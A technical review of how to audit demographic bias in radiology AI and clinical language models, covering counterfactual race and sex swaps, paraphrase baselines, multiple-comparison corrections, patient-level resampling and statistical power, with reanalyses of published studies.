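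The count of 32 erasures is hard to reconcile with the published formula. Greedy decoding and beam search used only 22 to 38 different terms, about 5% of the radiologists' vocabulary, so the model almost certainly never wrote most of the erased words. The formula should not flag words the model never wrote, but the researchers' software may handle them differently. This doesn't affect the evidence for the collapse, which comes from simple counts of unique reports and vocabulary size.

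Random sampling at temperature 0.7 restored most of the lost vocabulary, with 4 erasures, but it also created 45 new associations with one sex and reversed 33 others. Part of this trade-off is inevitable, because a model that uses fewer than 40 terms has few words that could acquire a new association. The absence of new associations under greedy decoding is therefore weak evidence of fairness. The sampled reports were also less accurate by the available measures. RaTEScore, which is designed to match clinicians' judgement, fell from 0.55 to 0.48. With top-k and top-p sampling, every report was unique, which is more variety than the radiologists produced and suggests that some of the variation was noise.

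Despite its name, the summary score, WAE, is a poor measure of erasure. Greedy decoding had the lowest WAE, which is supposed to be the best, although it erased 32 words. The score weights words by the generated text, so words that the model never wrote get no weight. Weighting by the human reports should correct this, but it gave greedy decoding an even lower score of 0.19. Chance alone should produce a score of around 1 even if no association had changed. The score is probably so low because missing words have large standard errors, which push their displacement towards zero.

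WAE did respond when Parikh and colleagues deliberately skewed the training data, using 67% men for one model and 67% women for another. The WAE of words associated with women minus that of words associated with men was −0.05 for the balanced model, +0.79 for the model trained mostly on men and −0.94 for the one trained mostly on women. Each skewed model distorted the vocabulary of the sex it had seen less often. BERTScore, the usual text score, stayed between 0.76 and 0.78 and did not reveal this distortion.

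### The pneumothorax example

The clearest new association was for "pneumothorax". Radiologists used the word about equally for both sexes (z = 0.15), but it was strongly associated with men when the model sampled at a low temperature (z = −5.69).

Such a large z means the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may still be moderate. If the word appeared 600 times in women's reports and 815 times in men's, the z would be −5.69. The count also includes both "small pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax". Parikh and colleagues describe the association as hallucinated, but the model may just have written "no pneumothorax" more often in men's reports. That would still be a difference in treatment, though far less dangerous than inventing collapsed lungs in men. An auditor could check by running a report labeller on the same reports and counting only the cases marked present.

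### The check on LLaVA-Rad

Parikh and colleagues repeated the comparison with LLaVA-Rad. On the ReXGradient images, switching from greedy decoding to sampling at temperature 0.7 raised the share of unique reports from 45.7% to 91.05% and cut erasures from 19 to 11. Bias flips rose from 5 to 11, but new biases fell from 6 to 5 and WAE fell from 1.17 to 1.03.

Greedy decoding is therefore linked to lost vocabulary in a second model too, though the loss is much smaller. The evidence that sampling creates new bias is weaker, because it is based on six extra flips and the paper gives no range for these counts across repeated runs. The very large increase in new associations may be specific to the fine-tuned Qwen model.

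### When a lost association is a clinical error

Leaving "mastectomy" out of a report can matter to a patient, because a missing breast makes the lung behind it look darker on an X-ray, and a history of breast cancer changes how a doctor reads a new spot on the lung. But no clinician has checked whether the words flagged in this audit correspond to omissions that matter, and Parikh and colleagues leave that to future work.

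Some lost associations could be improvements. Suppose radiologists mention mild wear of the spine more readily in women than in men whose X-rays look the same. A model that described both sexes the same way would lose the association, and the audit would count this as an erasure. The audit can also miss errors, because it compares totals rather than individual patients. A model that mentioned a mastectomy in the right number of women, but in the wrong women, would pass.

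The label can also describe the wrong problem. Corbière and colleagues found that Merlin, a model that reports abdominal CT, mentioned a hysterectomy (removal of the womb) in 84% of scans, including 86% of those in which the radiologist had described a prostate. These men could not have had the operation. In a word count, "hysterectomy" would lose nearly all of its association with women and could appear as an erasure, although the model wrote it far too often. The error becomes clear only when each draft is compared with the same patient's reference report.

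The audit covers only sex so far. Age would be a sensible next step, since Bhosale and colleagues found larger gaps by age than by sex. The log ratio compares only two groups at a time, so an auditor would have to compare each age band with a reference band. Many clinical words would also be too rare in the smaller bands to test.

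## Changing only the stated race or sex of a patient

All the comparisons so far are between different patients, who may also differ in illness, age and the machine that took their X-rays. A counterfactual test avoids this problem by changing only the stated race or sex, so any consistent difference in the output must come from those words. The method suits models that read text, such as those that suggest a diagnosis from a written history or simplify a finished report.

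### The procedure

1. Choose cases with a known diagnosis, or a task in which the right output is clear.
2. Exclude diseases that occur only or mainly in one sex. A man with an ovarian cyst is not another version of the same case.
3. Put the descriptor in the same place every time, for example "A 45-year-old Black woman" at the start of the history, and leave every other word alone.
4. Add a version with no descriptor and a version that rewords the case without changing its meaning.
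5. Run each version several times, because a model can give different answers to an identical prompt.
6. Compare the versions within each case.

The last step matters because most cases carry no information about the descriptor. Suppose a model diagnoses each of 200 cases twice, once with the patient described as White and once as Black.

| | Correct for the Black version | Wrong for the Black version |
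|---|---|---|
| Correct for the White version | 120 | 18 |
| Wrong for the White version | 12 | 50 |

The model is right about 69% of the White versions and 66% of the Black ones. In 170 of the 200 cases, changing the stated race makes no difference to whether the model is right. In the other 30, it is right about only the White version 18 times and only the Black version 12 times. Thirty tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly more than a third of the time, so this result is weak evidence that the model does worse for Black patients.

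Almost any edit to a prompt changes some answers, so the 30 changed answers do not by themselves show bias. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they reworded one sentence and kept the gender the same, it changed its answer to 14.1%. An auditor with only the first figure could have reported that gender alters about one answer in seven.

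The same researchers rechecked an earlier study that had reported that two Llama models were sensitive to gender and writing style when triaging patients. They compared each edit with a paraphrase that changed about the same share of the text. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, all for a more emotional writing style and none for gender. Comparing edits with the model's own variation between repeated runs was not enough to prevent false conclusions. Of 24 combinations of edit, task and model, 14 showed an effect larger than that variation, but 12 of those were not confirmed by the comparison with paraphrases.

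These null results don't rule out a real effect, which is harder to detect with only 100 cases in the triage study and paraphrases that can accidentally change the meaning. Counting changed answers also ignores their direction. If a gender swap and a paraphrase each change 15% of answers, but the swap nearly always moves women towards less urgent care, the model is biased. *Compared to What?* therefore includes a test of direction. When the researchers changed the person in a short biography from a man to a woman, two Qwen models shifted slightly from "professor" towards "nurse", usually by too little to change the answer.

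### What a changed answer means

A difference larger than the paraphrase baseline shows that the demographic words changed the output. The change isn't necessarily wrong, because some diseases are more common in some groups.

Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, asked three models to diagnose a chest X-ray without attaching one. The prompt said there was an image and gave the patient's age, race and sex. For a 32-year-old Black man, GPT-5.4 named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, in 77 of 100 runs. For a White man of the same age, its most common answer was a collapsed lung, in 54 runs. When the prompt didn't describe the patient, it named a disease in only 11 runs. Claude Opus 4.7 refused to diagnose most of the patients but named sarcoidosis in 43 runs for the young Black man and 13 for the young Black woman. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always refused.

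Any diagnosis is an error when the image is missing. It is less clear why the models chose sarcoidosis. The disease is more common among Black adults in the United States, and Vohra notes that a stereotype and accurate knowledge of disease rates would produce the same results in this experiment. When there is an image, it can be reasonable to use disease rates to choose between two diagnoses that look alike, but not to override what the image shows.

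A counterfactual test also misses bias that comes from the image. Every version of a case uses the same X-ray, which shows the original patient's body. If a model reads Black women's X-rays badly, it will read them equally badly whether the text describes the patient as a Black woman or a White man, so the test will find no difference. Some versions will contradict the image, for example when the text describes a man but the X-ray shows breast tissue.

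Models may also rely mostly on the text. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 model configurations multiple-choice questions about medical images. Average accuracy was 62.63% with the image and 53.96% without it. Changing the text of such a question mainly tests how the model reads the patient's history.

### Eight versions of 286 diagnostic puzzles

Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this kind in diagnostic radiology, reported in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*. They collected 330 cases from *Diagnosis Please*, a long-running quiz in the journal *Radiology*, and excluded 44 involving diseases much more common in one sex. For each of the remaining 286, they wrote eight versions that described the patient as Asian, Black, Hispanic or White and as male or female.

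GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash diagnosed every version from the history and either a written description of the imaging findings or the images themselves. The researchers used three prompts: a basic request for the most probable diagnosis, a self-consistency instruction to repeat the process ten times and reconcile the results, and a chain-of-thought instruction to think step by step. Running everything three times produced 123,552 responses. Three radiologists judged the diagnoses, and an answer counted as correct if at least two accepted it.

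| Model | Accuracy with written findings | Accuracy with images | Significant race differences | Significant sex differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5–82.3% | 48.3–51.4% | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.3–56.6% | 24.1–26.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.1–57.8% | 24.7–28.9% | 3 | 3 |

Horiuchi and colleagues express the differences as odds ratios. The odds of a correct diagnosis are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's, so 1 means no difference. The significant ratios ranged from 0.85 to 1.19. The 0.85 comes from Gemini, which, when given images and the basic prompt, was right in 25.8% of answers for Black women and 28.9% for Hispanic women, a difference of about 27 answers out of 858.

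The study concludes that the models showed racial and sex biases, and that their accuracy was most likely to be significantly lower for Black patients. But it made 216 comparisons by race and 72 by sex, and counted a result as significant if its *P* value was below 0.05. Even if the descriptors had no effect, about 5% of the comparisons would be significant by chance. The expected counts below are the writer's calculation.

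| Comparisons | Number | Expected by chance | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, all prompts | 216 | 10.8 | 10 |
| Sex, all prompts | 72 | 3.6 | 4 |
| Both, basic prompt | 96 | 4.8 | 10 |
| Both, self-consistency | 96 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Both, chain-of-thought | 96 | 4.8 | 0 |

The totals are almost exactly what chance would produce. The comparisons are correlated because the six pairs of racial groups reuse the same four accuracies. This doesn't change the expected count, but it makes the actual count more variable, since one unusual score can produce several significant results. That seems to have happened with the images, where six of the ten race differences come from three scores, which were low for Black women with GPT-5, low for Asian women with Claude and high for Hispanic women with Gemini.

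The *P* values are also consistent with chance. About three of the 288 would be expected to fall below 0.01 by chance alone, and none did. Chance could also explain the finding about Black patients, who were the lower-scoring group in four of the ten significant race differences. An even spread over four groups would give 2.5. With such a spread and ten independent results, a given group would be the lower-scoring one four or more times in over a fifth of studies.

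Horiuchi and colleagues chose not to correct for multiple comparisons because the study was exploratory and a strict correction could have hidden real differences. They acknowledge that this might overestimate the bias. The choice is reasonable for finding hypotheses to test on new cases, but the results don't support the conclusion that these models are biased.

The difference between prompts is harder to dismiss as chance than the total number of significant results. All significant differences disappeared with the chain-of-thought prompt, and the researchers suggest that it may reduce bias. If the descriptors had no effect, a given prompt would produce no significant results between 2% and 7% of the time, by this report's estimate, depending on how much the comparisons overlap. Any of the three prompts could have been the one to do so by chance. The odds ratios also changed less between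 prompts than the number of significant results suggests. For Black compared with White women, GPT-5 with images had an odds ratio of 0.90 with the basic prompt and 0.95 with chain-of-thought, and the confidence interval for the second figure (0.86 to 1.06) includes the first. The researchers found that overall accuracy did not differ between prompts, but they did not test whether the demographic gaps differed, so chain-of-thought prompting still needs a direct test as a remedy for bias.

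The study doesn't establish that the models treat everyone equally. When GPT-5 was given written findings and the basic prompt, the odds ratio for a correct diagnosis in Black men compared with White men was 1.06, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.20. That interval is compatible with accuracy anywhere from about one percentage point lower to nearly three points higher for Black men. Averaging over 286 very different cases can also cancel out real effects. For example, a model that suggests sarcoidosis too readily for Black patients would do better on cases of sarcoidosis and worse on cases that resemble it, with little change in overall accuracy.

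The cases were also online before the developers trained these models. A model that has memorized a published case may give the right answer whatever the patient's stated race, which would hide its sensitivity to the descriptor in less familiar cases. Finally, the study had no version of the cases without race and sex. If a model does worse for Black than for White patients, the comparison can't show whether the word "Black" lowered its accuracy or "White" raised it.

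### A dental audit with smaller but more reliable effects

In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026) gave 705 panoramic dental X-rays to Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, always with the same history of a 42-year-old with three weeks of tooth pain. Ten versions of each case combined five racial or ethnic groups with two sexes. Two more versions gave no race or sex; one marked those fields "Not stated" and the other left them out. The models produced 25,380 outputs, each with a diagnosis, a treatment plan and scores for urgency, prognosis and other measures.

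The last two versions contain the same information about the patient, but the models scored some images differently between them. The first column of figures below shows the share of the 705 images whose score differed between those two versions, as calculated by the writer. The second shows how often the score changed when the researchers replaced "Not stated" with a race and sex.

| Score | "Not stated" compared with no fields | Race and sex filled in |
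|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, confidence | 52% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5.4, invasiveness of treatment | 11% | 8.2% |
| Claude, confidence | 9% | 9.7% |
| Claude, prognosis | 5% | 6.2% |
| Gemini, invasiveness of treatment | 5% | 3.8% |
| Gemini, prognosis | 6% | 4.6% |

Adding two empty fields changed about as many scores as adding the same fields filled in, so the number of changed scores is not evidence of demographic bias here, just as in the paraphrase experiment. Comparing the racial groups with one another gives better evidence, because all of those versions have the same fields.

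These comparisons found small, systematic differences. On a five-point scale from excellent to hopeless, Claude rated the prognosis of Black patients 0.055 points worse on average than that of White patients, and the prognosis of Asian patients 0.029 points better. On another five-point scale, GPT-5.4 recommended more invasive treatment for Hispanic patients than for White patients, by 0.052 points, and Gemini recommended more invasive treatment for Black patients than for White patients, by 0.026 points. Every effect on these scales was less than 6% of the distance between adjacent categories.

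Unlike the quiz results, these effects remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. Saravi and colleagues had five main outcomes, so they divided the usual 5% threshold by five and required a *P* value below 0.01. They compared four groups with White patients on these outcomes in each of three models, which gives up to 60 comparisons by race. On average, fewer than one would meet that threshold by chance, and at least 13 did. The four differences above would also remain significant after a correction for all 60 comparisons, by the writer's calculation.

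Each individual score is a whole number, so an average difference of 0.055 points means that, for every 1,000 X-rays, a net 55 move one category towards a worse prognosis when the text describes a Black rather than a White patient. Most patients would see no change, but a few would get a noticeably different prognosis.

It's hard to know what these changes would mean in practice, because the models often misread the X-rays. Gemini gave an impacted tooth as the main diagnosis in 85.1% of images and GPT-5.4 in 83.8%, but the dataset's experts marked one in only 36.0%, so both models must have been wrong on nearly half of the images by the experts' annotations. Claude named an impacted tooth in just 2.6% of images and usually diagnosed deep decay. Saravi and colleagues did not score the models' accuracy, and they describe their results as sensitivity to demographic cues rather than clinical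 bias. They also note that the choice of model affected the recommendations more than any demographic label did.

The two studies disagree about whether the effect of race depends on sex. With images, the quiz study found racial differences only among women, whereas the dental audit tested for such a dependence and found no significant sign of it in any model. This is another reason to suspect that the quiz study's pattern arose by chance, though the dental audit was a narrower test because it used only dental X-rays with a single fixed history. It also used only one wording of the prompt, so other wordings could produce larger or smaller effects.

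### Simplified reports for patients of different races

In both of these studies, the models were asked for a medical judgement, to which race or sex could occasionally be relevant. The experiment on simplified reports in the review by Omar and colleagues avoids that complication. In *Even with ChatGPT, race matters*, Amin, Forman and Davis (2024) gave 750 radiology reports to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the request "I am a ___ patient. Simplify this radiology report", and filled the blank with each of five racial categories from the US census. They calculated each answer's reading grade, an estimate of the years of schooling needed to understand it.

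GPT-3.5 wrote at a significantly lower reading grade level for Black patients and American Indian or Alaska Native patients than for White and Asian patients. The abstract reports this result only for GPT-3.5, though later papers often cite it as a general finding about Black patients. For GPT-4, the abstract names only two differences: Asian patients received more difficult text than American Indian or Alaska Native patients, and more difficult text than Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander patients.

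A lower reading grade isn't necessarily a disadvantage. Many patients would prefer the simpler text, and the White and Asian patients may have received the less useful version. The problem is that the model adjusted the difficulty by race without being asked to. Explanations should be suited to a patient's education or stated wishes. The abstract doesn't report how large the differences were, and reading-grade formulas are based mostly on the length of words and sentences, so they don't show whether the simpler version left out a finding.

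Later studies of related tasks have found different results. *The Biased Oracle* (2025) had GPT and Claude models explain diagnoses to patients, and found only slight differences in readability by gender and geographical group, with no consistent pattern, though both models adjusted their language to the patient's level of education. *Dr. Bias* (2025) found larger differences in general medical advice. Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients received longer and more complex text, whereas in the 2024 study GPT-4 had given them simpler text than Asian patients. Omar and colleagues also list an earlier study by Hanna and co-workers that found no significant racial differences in how positive or subjective GPT-3.5's healthcare texts were.

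*Dr. Bias* reports that its three largest differences roughly doubled when the researchers combined ethnicity with sex. Some increase was inevitable because combining them creates more groups, each of them smaller. None of these later studies involved simplifying radiology reports, so they can't confirm or refute the 2024 result. Repeating that experiment with current models would take few resources, and it should include several harmless rewordings and a request that doesn't mention race.

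### Matching real patients with similar X-rays

A report generator that receives only an X-ray has no stated race or sex to change. Bhosale and colleagues therefore compared the scores of reports generated for real patients from different groups whose X-rays looked alike. For each patient in their MIMIC-CXR test set, they searched the other groups for the most similar image, using an image model's embeddings. Both patients had to have the same CheXpert labels, and the similarity had to exceed 0.7. For example, a woman with a pleural effusion might be matched with the man with an effusion whose X-ray looked most like hers.

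They did this for LLaVA-Rad and for their own model, FairLLaVA, which they trained to narrow demographic gaps. The table shows the gaps in points, with the ordinary gap between LLaVA-Rad's group averages for comparison.

| Attribute | LLaVA-Rad, group averages, GREEN | LLaVA-Rad, pairs, GREEN | FairLLaVA, pairs, GREEN | LLaVA-Rad, pairs, RadGraph F1 | FairLLaVA, pairs, RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
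| Race | 8.02 | 24.45 | 23.08 | 13.71 | 6.65 |
| Age | 16.91 | 21.44 | 17.65 | 27.44 | 20.34 |
| Sex | 2.29 | 21.60 | 18.90 | 17.93 | 16.92 |

The GREEN results cast doubt on Bhosale and colleagues' interpretation of a large gap between matched patients as a sign that the model relies on demographic cues. The age gap is more than seven times the sex gap when group averages are compared, but the two are almost identical between matched pairs. If the pairs measured the effect of demographics, the age gap should still be larger. More likely, any two patients, however similar, get reports whose scores differ by about 20 points.

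The same explanation could account for some of FairLLaVA's improvement, because a model whose reports vary less in quality would have smaller gaps between any two patients. A better comparison would include same-group pairs as a baseline and keep the direction of each difference, so that pairs in which the Black patient got the better report could offset pairs in which the White patient did.

Even then, the match would be imperfect, because two patients with the same labels can differ in how severe their findings are. The similarity score should reflect such differences, but embeddings also contain information about race, sex and age, so the search may select more patients who look demographically alike. Patients with no close match drop out, and they may be the ones whose X-rays are most unusual for their group.

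Researchers can also alter the X-ray itself. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) used synthetic chest X-rays to show each patient as male and female at eight ages from 20 to 90, then ran a pleural effusion classifier on all 16 images of each patient. To check whether the method could find a known bias, the researchers also trained classifiers on data that excluded most of the men with an effusion and most of the women without one, so that the classifiers could learn to treat a female chest as a sign of effusion.

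Comparing male and female versions of the same patient's image can directly reveal a bias that AUROC hides, such as a classifier scoring every woman slightly too high. But the test is reliable only if the image generator leaves signs of disease unchanged. If it also adds or removes a little fluid when it changes the patient's sex, the classifier will look biased even though it responded correctly to the image.

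## Telling a real gap from chance

Most audits compare groups made up of different patients, and by chance some groups will contain more cases that are easy for the model. This can create an apparent disparity in the fairness gap, which is the best group's score minus the worst group's. The gap can never be negative, because the auditor uses the same scores to identify the best and worst groups. Its average over many test sets is therefore above zero even for a model that treats every group equally.

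### How large a gap chance produces

Suppose a model is right about a share $p$ of patients in each of two groups, and the auditor tests $n$ patients from each. Each group's measured accuracy varies around $p$ with a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and the difference between the two has a standard error of $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}$. Subtracting the lower score from the higher one removes the sign of that difference. The average size of a normally distributed error, ignoring its sign, is about 0.8 times its standard deviation, so

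$$\text{expected gap} \approx 0.8\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With four groups, one is more likely to score unusually high or low by chance, so the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores is about 2.06 times the standard error of a single group's score. The table gives the expected gaps for a model that is right half the time in every group.

| Patients per group | Two groups | Four groups |
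|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.8 points | 3.3 points |
| 100 | 5.6 points | 10.3 points |

Halving the gap expected from chance takes four times as many patients. For sensitivity, the sample size $n$ counts only patients who have the finding. If two groups each have 1,000 patients but only 50 with a pneumothorax, and the model's true sensitivity is 80% in both, chance alone produces an average gap of 6.4 percentage points.

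The number of groups also distorts comparisons between attributes. If an auditor divides 1,000 patients into two equal groups by sex, a model with 50% accuracy for everyone has an expected gap of 2.5 points. Dividing the same patients into five equal age bands raises the expected gap to 8.2 points, so the model looks more biased by age than by sex. The audit by Bhosale and colleagues compared two large sex groups but five racial groups, some of them very small, so chance alone would tend to make its racial gaps larger than its sex gaps.

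### Subtracting the part due to chance

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six common summaries of group differences, including the best score minus the worst. All six exaggerated the true differences on average. For one of them, the variance between groups, the exaggeration has a simple formula. It equals the average of the groups' squared standard errors, so an auditor can subtract it:

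$$\text{corrected variance} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k}(Y_k-\bar{Y})^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\hat{\sigma}_k^2$$

Here $K$ is the number of groups, $Y_k$ is the score of group $k$, $\bar{Y}$ is the average of the group scores and $\hat{\sigma}_k$ is the standard error of $Y_k$. If the result is negative, the auditor sets it to zero.

If a model's accuracies for four groups of 100 patients are 46%, 49%, 52% and 55%, the largest gap is 9 points. The variance between the groups is 15 squared points, but sampling error alone would produce about 25, so the variance corrected for sampling error is zero. The data provide no evidence of a real difference, although they can't rule one out.

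Confidence intervals need a correction too. Auditors often compute them with a bootstrap, which redraws the cases at random many times and recalculates the score each time. Each redraw adds sampling error to the error already in the data, which inflates the differences again. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people with identical true accuracy, so the true variance between groups was zero. In 1,000 simulations, none of the 95% bootstrap intervals contained zero, with or without the correction above. After a second correction, for the error that the redraws add, 99.7% of the intervals did.

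The choice of method can change the conclusion. The researchers trained a classifier on census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The ordinary intervals indicated clear racial and age differences in the classifier's sensitivity, but the double-corrected intervals included zero.

An interval for the best score minus the worst will almost never include zero, because that difference can't be negative. An interval that excludes zero is therefore not proof of a real gap. Lotfinia and colleagues report a racial gap in AUROC of 0.041 for one pneumothorax classifier, with an interval from 0.017 to 0.112, but the corrected *P* value was 0.54.

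The corrected variance is better suited to audits with dozens of groups than to most radiology audits, which have two to five. It doesn't identify which group the model performs badly for. With so few groups, the signed difference between two groups named in advance is easier to interpret.

### Resampling patients instead of images

All these formulas assume independent cases, but a patient in intensive care may have an X-ray every day. If a model mistakes an old scar for pneumonia, it will probably do so in each of that patient's images. In the extreme case, 100 images from 25 patients contain only 25 independent results, and the true margin of error is twice the one calculated by treating the images as independent.

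To estimate the gap expected by chance, Lotfinia and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples of patients with replacement, including all of a patient's images each time that patient was drawn. In each sample, they subtracted each group's actual score from its resampled score, which left only the sampling error, and then subtracted the lowest error from the highest to get a chance gap. The average of these gaps is their estimate. The *P* value is roughly the share of samples in which the chance gap was at least as large as the observed one.

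They also measured what happens when an auditor counts images instead. They shuffled patients' recorded race 100 times, so any racial difference was due to chance, and tested classifiers for 13 findings built on two image models. With the shuffled data, a sound test should give a *P* value below 0.05 about 5% of the time.

| Measure | False alarms, counting images | False alarms, resampling patients | Chance gap from patients divided by chance gap from images |
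|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 13.3% | 6.2% | 1.18 |
| Sensitivity | 20.7% | 6.5% | 1.44 |
| False positive rate | 52.0% | 5.2% | 2.10 |

The last column gives medians across the real race, sex, age and insurance comparisons for 117 classifiers. Because the chance gap shrinks with the square root of the sample size, a ratio of 2.10 means 1,000 images carried about as much information on false positives as 230 independent ones. The ratio is probably highest for false positives because most images lack any given finding, so a patient with many X-rays contributes many images to that measure.

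Published gaps can be real even when researchers count images instead of patients. In the same study, 1,036 of 1,404 real differences were significant when the researchers counted images, and 911 were significant when they resampled patients. They also checked 22 published studies of medical imaging models, nine of which reported group scores and sizes in enough detail. Of the 49 gaps in sensitivity or false positive rate in those nine studies, 36 were larger than chance would explain. Of the 21 gaps from chest X-ray studies, 16 were still significant after a further adjustment for repeated images.

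### What a non-significant result can hide

A careful test can still miss a real gap. Its statistical power is the probability that it detects a gap of a given size. Lotfinia and colleagues measured this by adding random noise to the classifier's scores for the smallest of the shuffled racial groups, which made the classifier worse for that group. The test detected the resulting gap only 25% of the time when the median AUROC difference was 0.042, and 64% of the time when it was 0.078. The test set was one of the larger ones in the field, with about 15,000 patients whose race was recorded.

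The researchers report how large a gap each test needed to reach significance. In the Boston data, the median racial gap in AUROC was 0.060, and chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.046. A typical test needed a gap above 0.082, even before correction for multiple tests. The absence of significant racial gaps in AUROC therefore does not rule out moderate ones.

*Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* drew a stronger conclusion from much less data. It audited the report generator UniRG-CXR on CheXpert Plus and found *P* values of 0.05 or higher in all 12 comparisons by sex, age and race. The researchers interpreted this as "equitable performance across demographics", although RadCliQ scores were 1.13 for White women and 0.92 for non-White women.

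The researchers give no group sizes or intervals for these comparisons, but other papers describe the same test set of 200 studies. *From pre-training to downstream performance* (Krones, 2026) lists 112 White, 24 Asian and 8 Black patients, leaving 56 of another or unrecorded race. The shares of women imply roughly 43 White women and 47 other women, though the latter group would be smaller if the audit left out patients with no recorded race. *RadEval* reports that only 74 studies in this set have a findings section, so an audit of findings alone might have had about 16 women in each group.

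The published figures also set a lower limit on the gap the test could reliably detect. The paper gives the difference as 0.22, calculated before rounding. A *P* value of 0.05 or more means that the difference was at most 1.96 standard errors, so the standard error was at least 0.11. A real gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which is at least 0.31 here, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the real gap were 0.22, the test would miss it at least half the time.

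The smallest detectable gap was probably larger than 0.31. *ReXrank* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) scored the older MAIRA-2 on the findings sections of this test set and reports a margin of ±0.10 for all patients together. If UniRG-CXR's scores vary as much and each group of women makes up a little under a quarter of the patients, the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.4 or more.

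A 95% interval for the difference between White and non-White women would run from zero or below to 0.44 or above. Report quality could therefore be equal for the two groups, or the gap could be much larger than UniRG-CXR's lead of 0.25 over MAIRA-2. The result doesn't establish a disadvantage for non-White women, since the largest of 12 differences will often look sizeable by chance. UniRG-CXR's reports did score higher than the second-best model's in every group.

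A larger test was possible because the researchers also scored UniRG-CXR on 2,347 studies from Boston, where linked hospital records include race. Many of those studies come from repeat visits by the same patients, so the audit would have had to resample patients rather than individual studies.

### A working rule

1. **Name the main comparisons in advance.** An auditor might choose sensitivity for pleural effusion in Black compared with White patients, and label everything else exploratory.
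2. **Give an interval for each signed difference.** The sign shows which group does worse, and the interval should come from resampling patients.
3. **Correct for the number of comparisons.** Otherwise a long list will contain some significant results by chance, as the quiz study by Horiuchi and colleagues probably did.
4. **State the smallest gap that would matter clinically.** This is a medical judgement, and the auditor should make it before seeing the results.

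Software can do much of the calculation. *meval*, a medical imaging toolbox (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), estimates uncertainty and corrects for multiple comparisons. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each group with all other patients and uses Wilson intervals for each group's sensitivity. Unlike bootstrap intervals, these remain informative in tiny groups. If a model misses all three cases in a group, the Wilson interval for the miss rate runs from 44% to 100%. The Wilson formula assumes independent cases, so it needs one image per patient.

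The same study corrects for multiple comparisons by dividing the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, as the dental audit did. With 12 comparisons, this raises the smallest gap a test can reliably detect by about a third, which is a good reason to keep the main list short.

Suppose the auditor decides that a 5-point difference in sensitivity would matter. If the whole interval lies between −5 and +5 points, the audit supports the claim that the groups are equal for practical purposes. If it lies entirely above +5 or below −5, there is a gap that matters. An interval that crosses either limit is inconclusive. At a sensitivity of 80%, a margin of ±5 points requires about 490 patients with the finding in each group. Lotfinia and colleagues had 552 Hispanic patients, so they could have reached that precision only if almost nine in ten of them had the finding.

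## Tracing a gap to its cause

A gap too large to be due to chance can have several explanations, and the right response depends on the cause. A hospital can correct some gaps by moving a decision threshold, but others require a better model or better labels.

### Worse ranking or shifted scores

A model may miss more findings in one group because it is worse at telling that group's sick patients from its healthy ones. Or it may tell them apart just as well but give everyone in the group lower scores. Suppose the scores in three groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the model reports a finding when the score is above 1.

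| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score without the finding | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Average score with the finding | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| False positive rate | 16% | 24% | 16% |
| Sensitivity | 69% | 79% | 50% |

Group B's scores are 0.3 higher than group A's, for sick and healthy patients alike. The model ranks patients equally well within both groups, but at the shared threshold it detects more of the disease in group B and raises more false alarms. With a threshold of 1.3, group B would have the same rates as group A. The model ranks group C's patients less well, so no threshold can match both group A's sensitivity and its false positive rate. Lowering group C's threshold to 0.5 would raise its sensitivity to 69%, but would almost double its false positive rate to 31%.

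An auditor who has only the false positive rate and sensitivity can estimate how well the model separates sick from healthy patients, provided the scores in both groups of patients are roughly normal with equal spread. In group A, a false positive rate of 16% means the threshold is 1.0 standard deviation above the average healthy score, and a sensitivity of 69% means it is 0.5 below the average sick score, so the two averages are 1.5 standard deviations apart. The same calculation gives 1.5 for group B and 1.0 for group C.

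### Racial gaps in 117 classifiers

Lotfinia and colleagues looked for both patterns in 117 chest X-ray classifiers, built on nine public image encoders to detect 13 findings. Each classifier used one threshold for all patients. The table shows the gaps between racial groups within each hospital.

| | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers with a significant gap in AUROC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
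| Classifiers with a significant gap in false positive rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median gap in false positive rate | 11.8 points | 5.9 points |
| Median gap expected by chance | 3.8 points | 2.9 points |

The typical Boston classifier produced 12 more false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding for the group with the highest false-alarm rate than for the group with the lowest.

If the scores are shifted, the group with the fewest false alarms should also have the most missed findings. In Boston, one racial group had both the lowest false positive rate and the lowest sensitivity in 60 classifiers, compared with about 29 expected if the two rates were unrelated. At Stanford the figures were 48 and 39, which is much weaker support for a shift.

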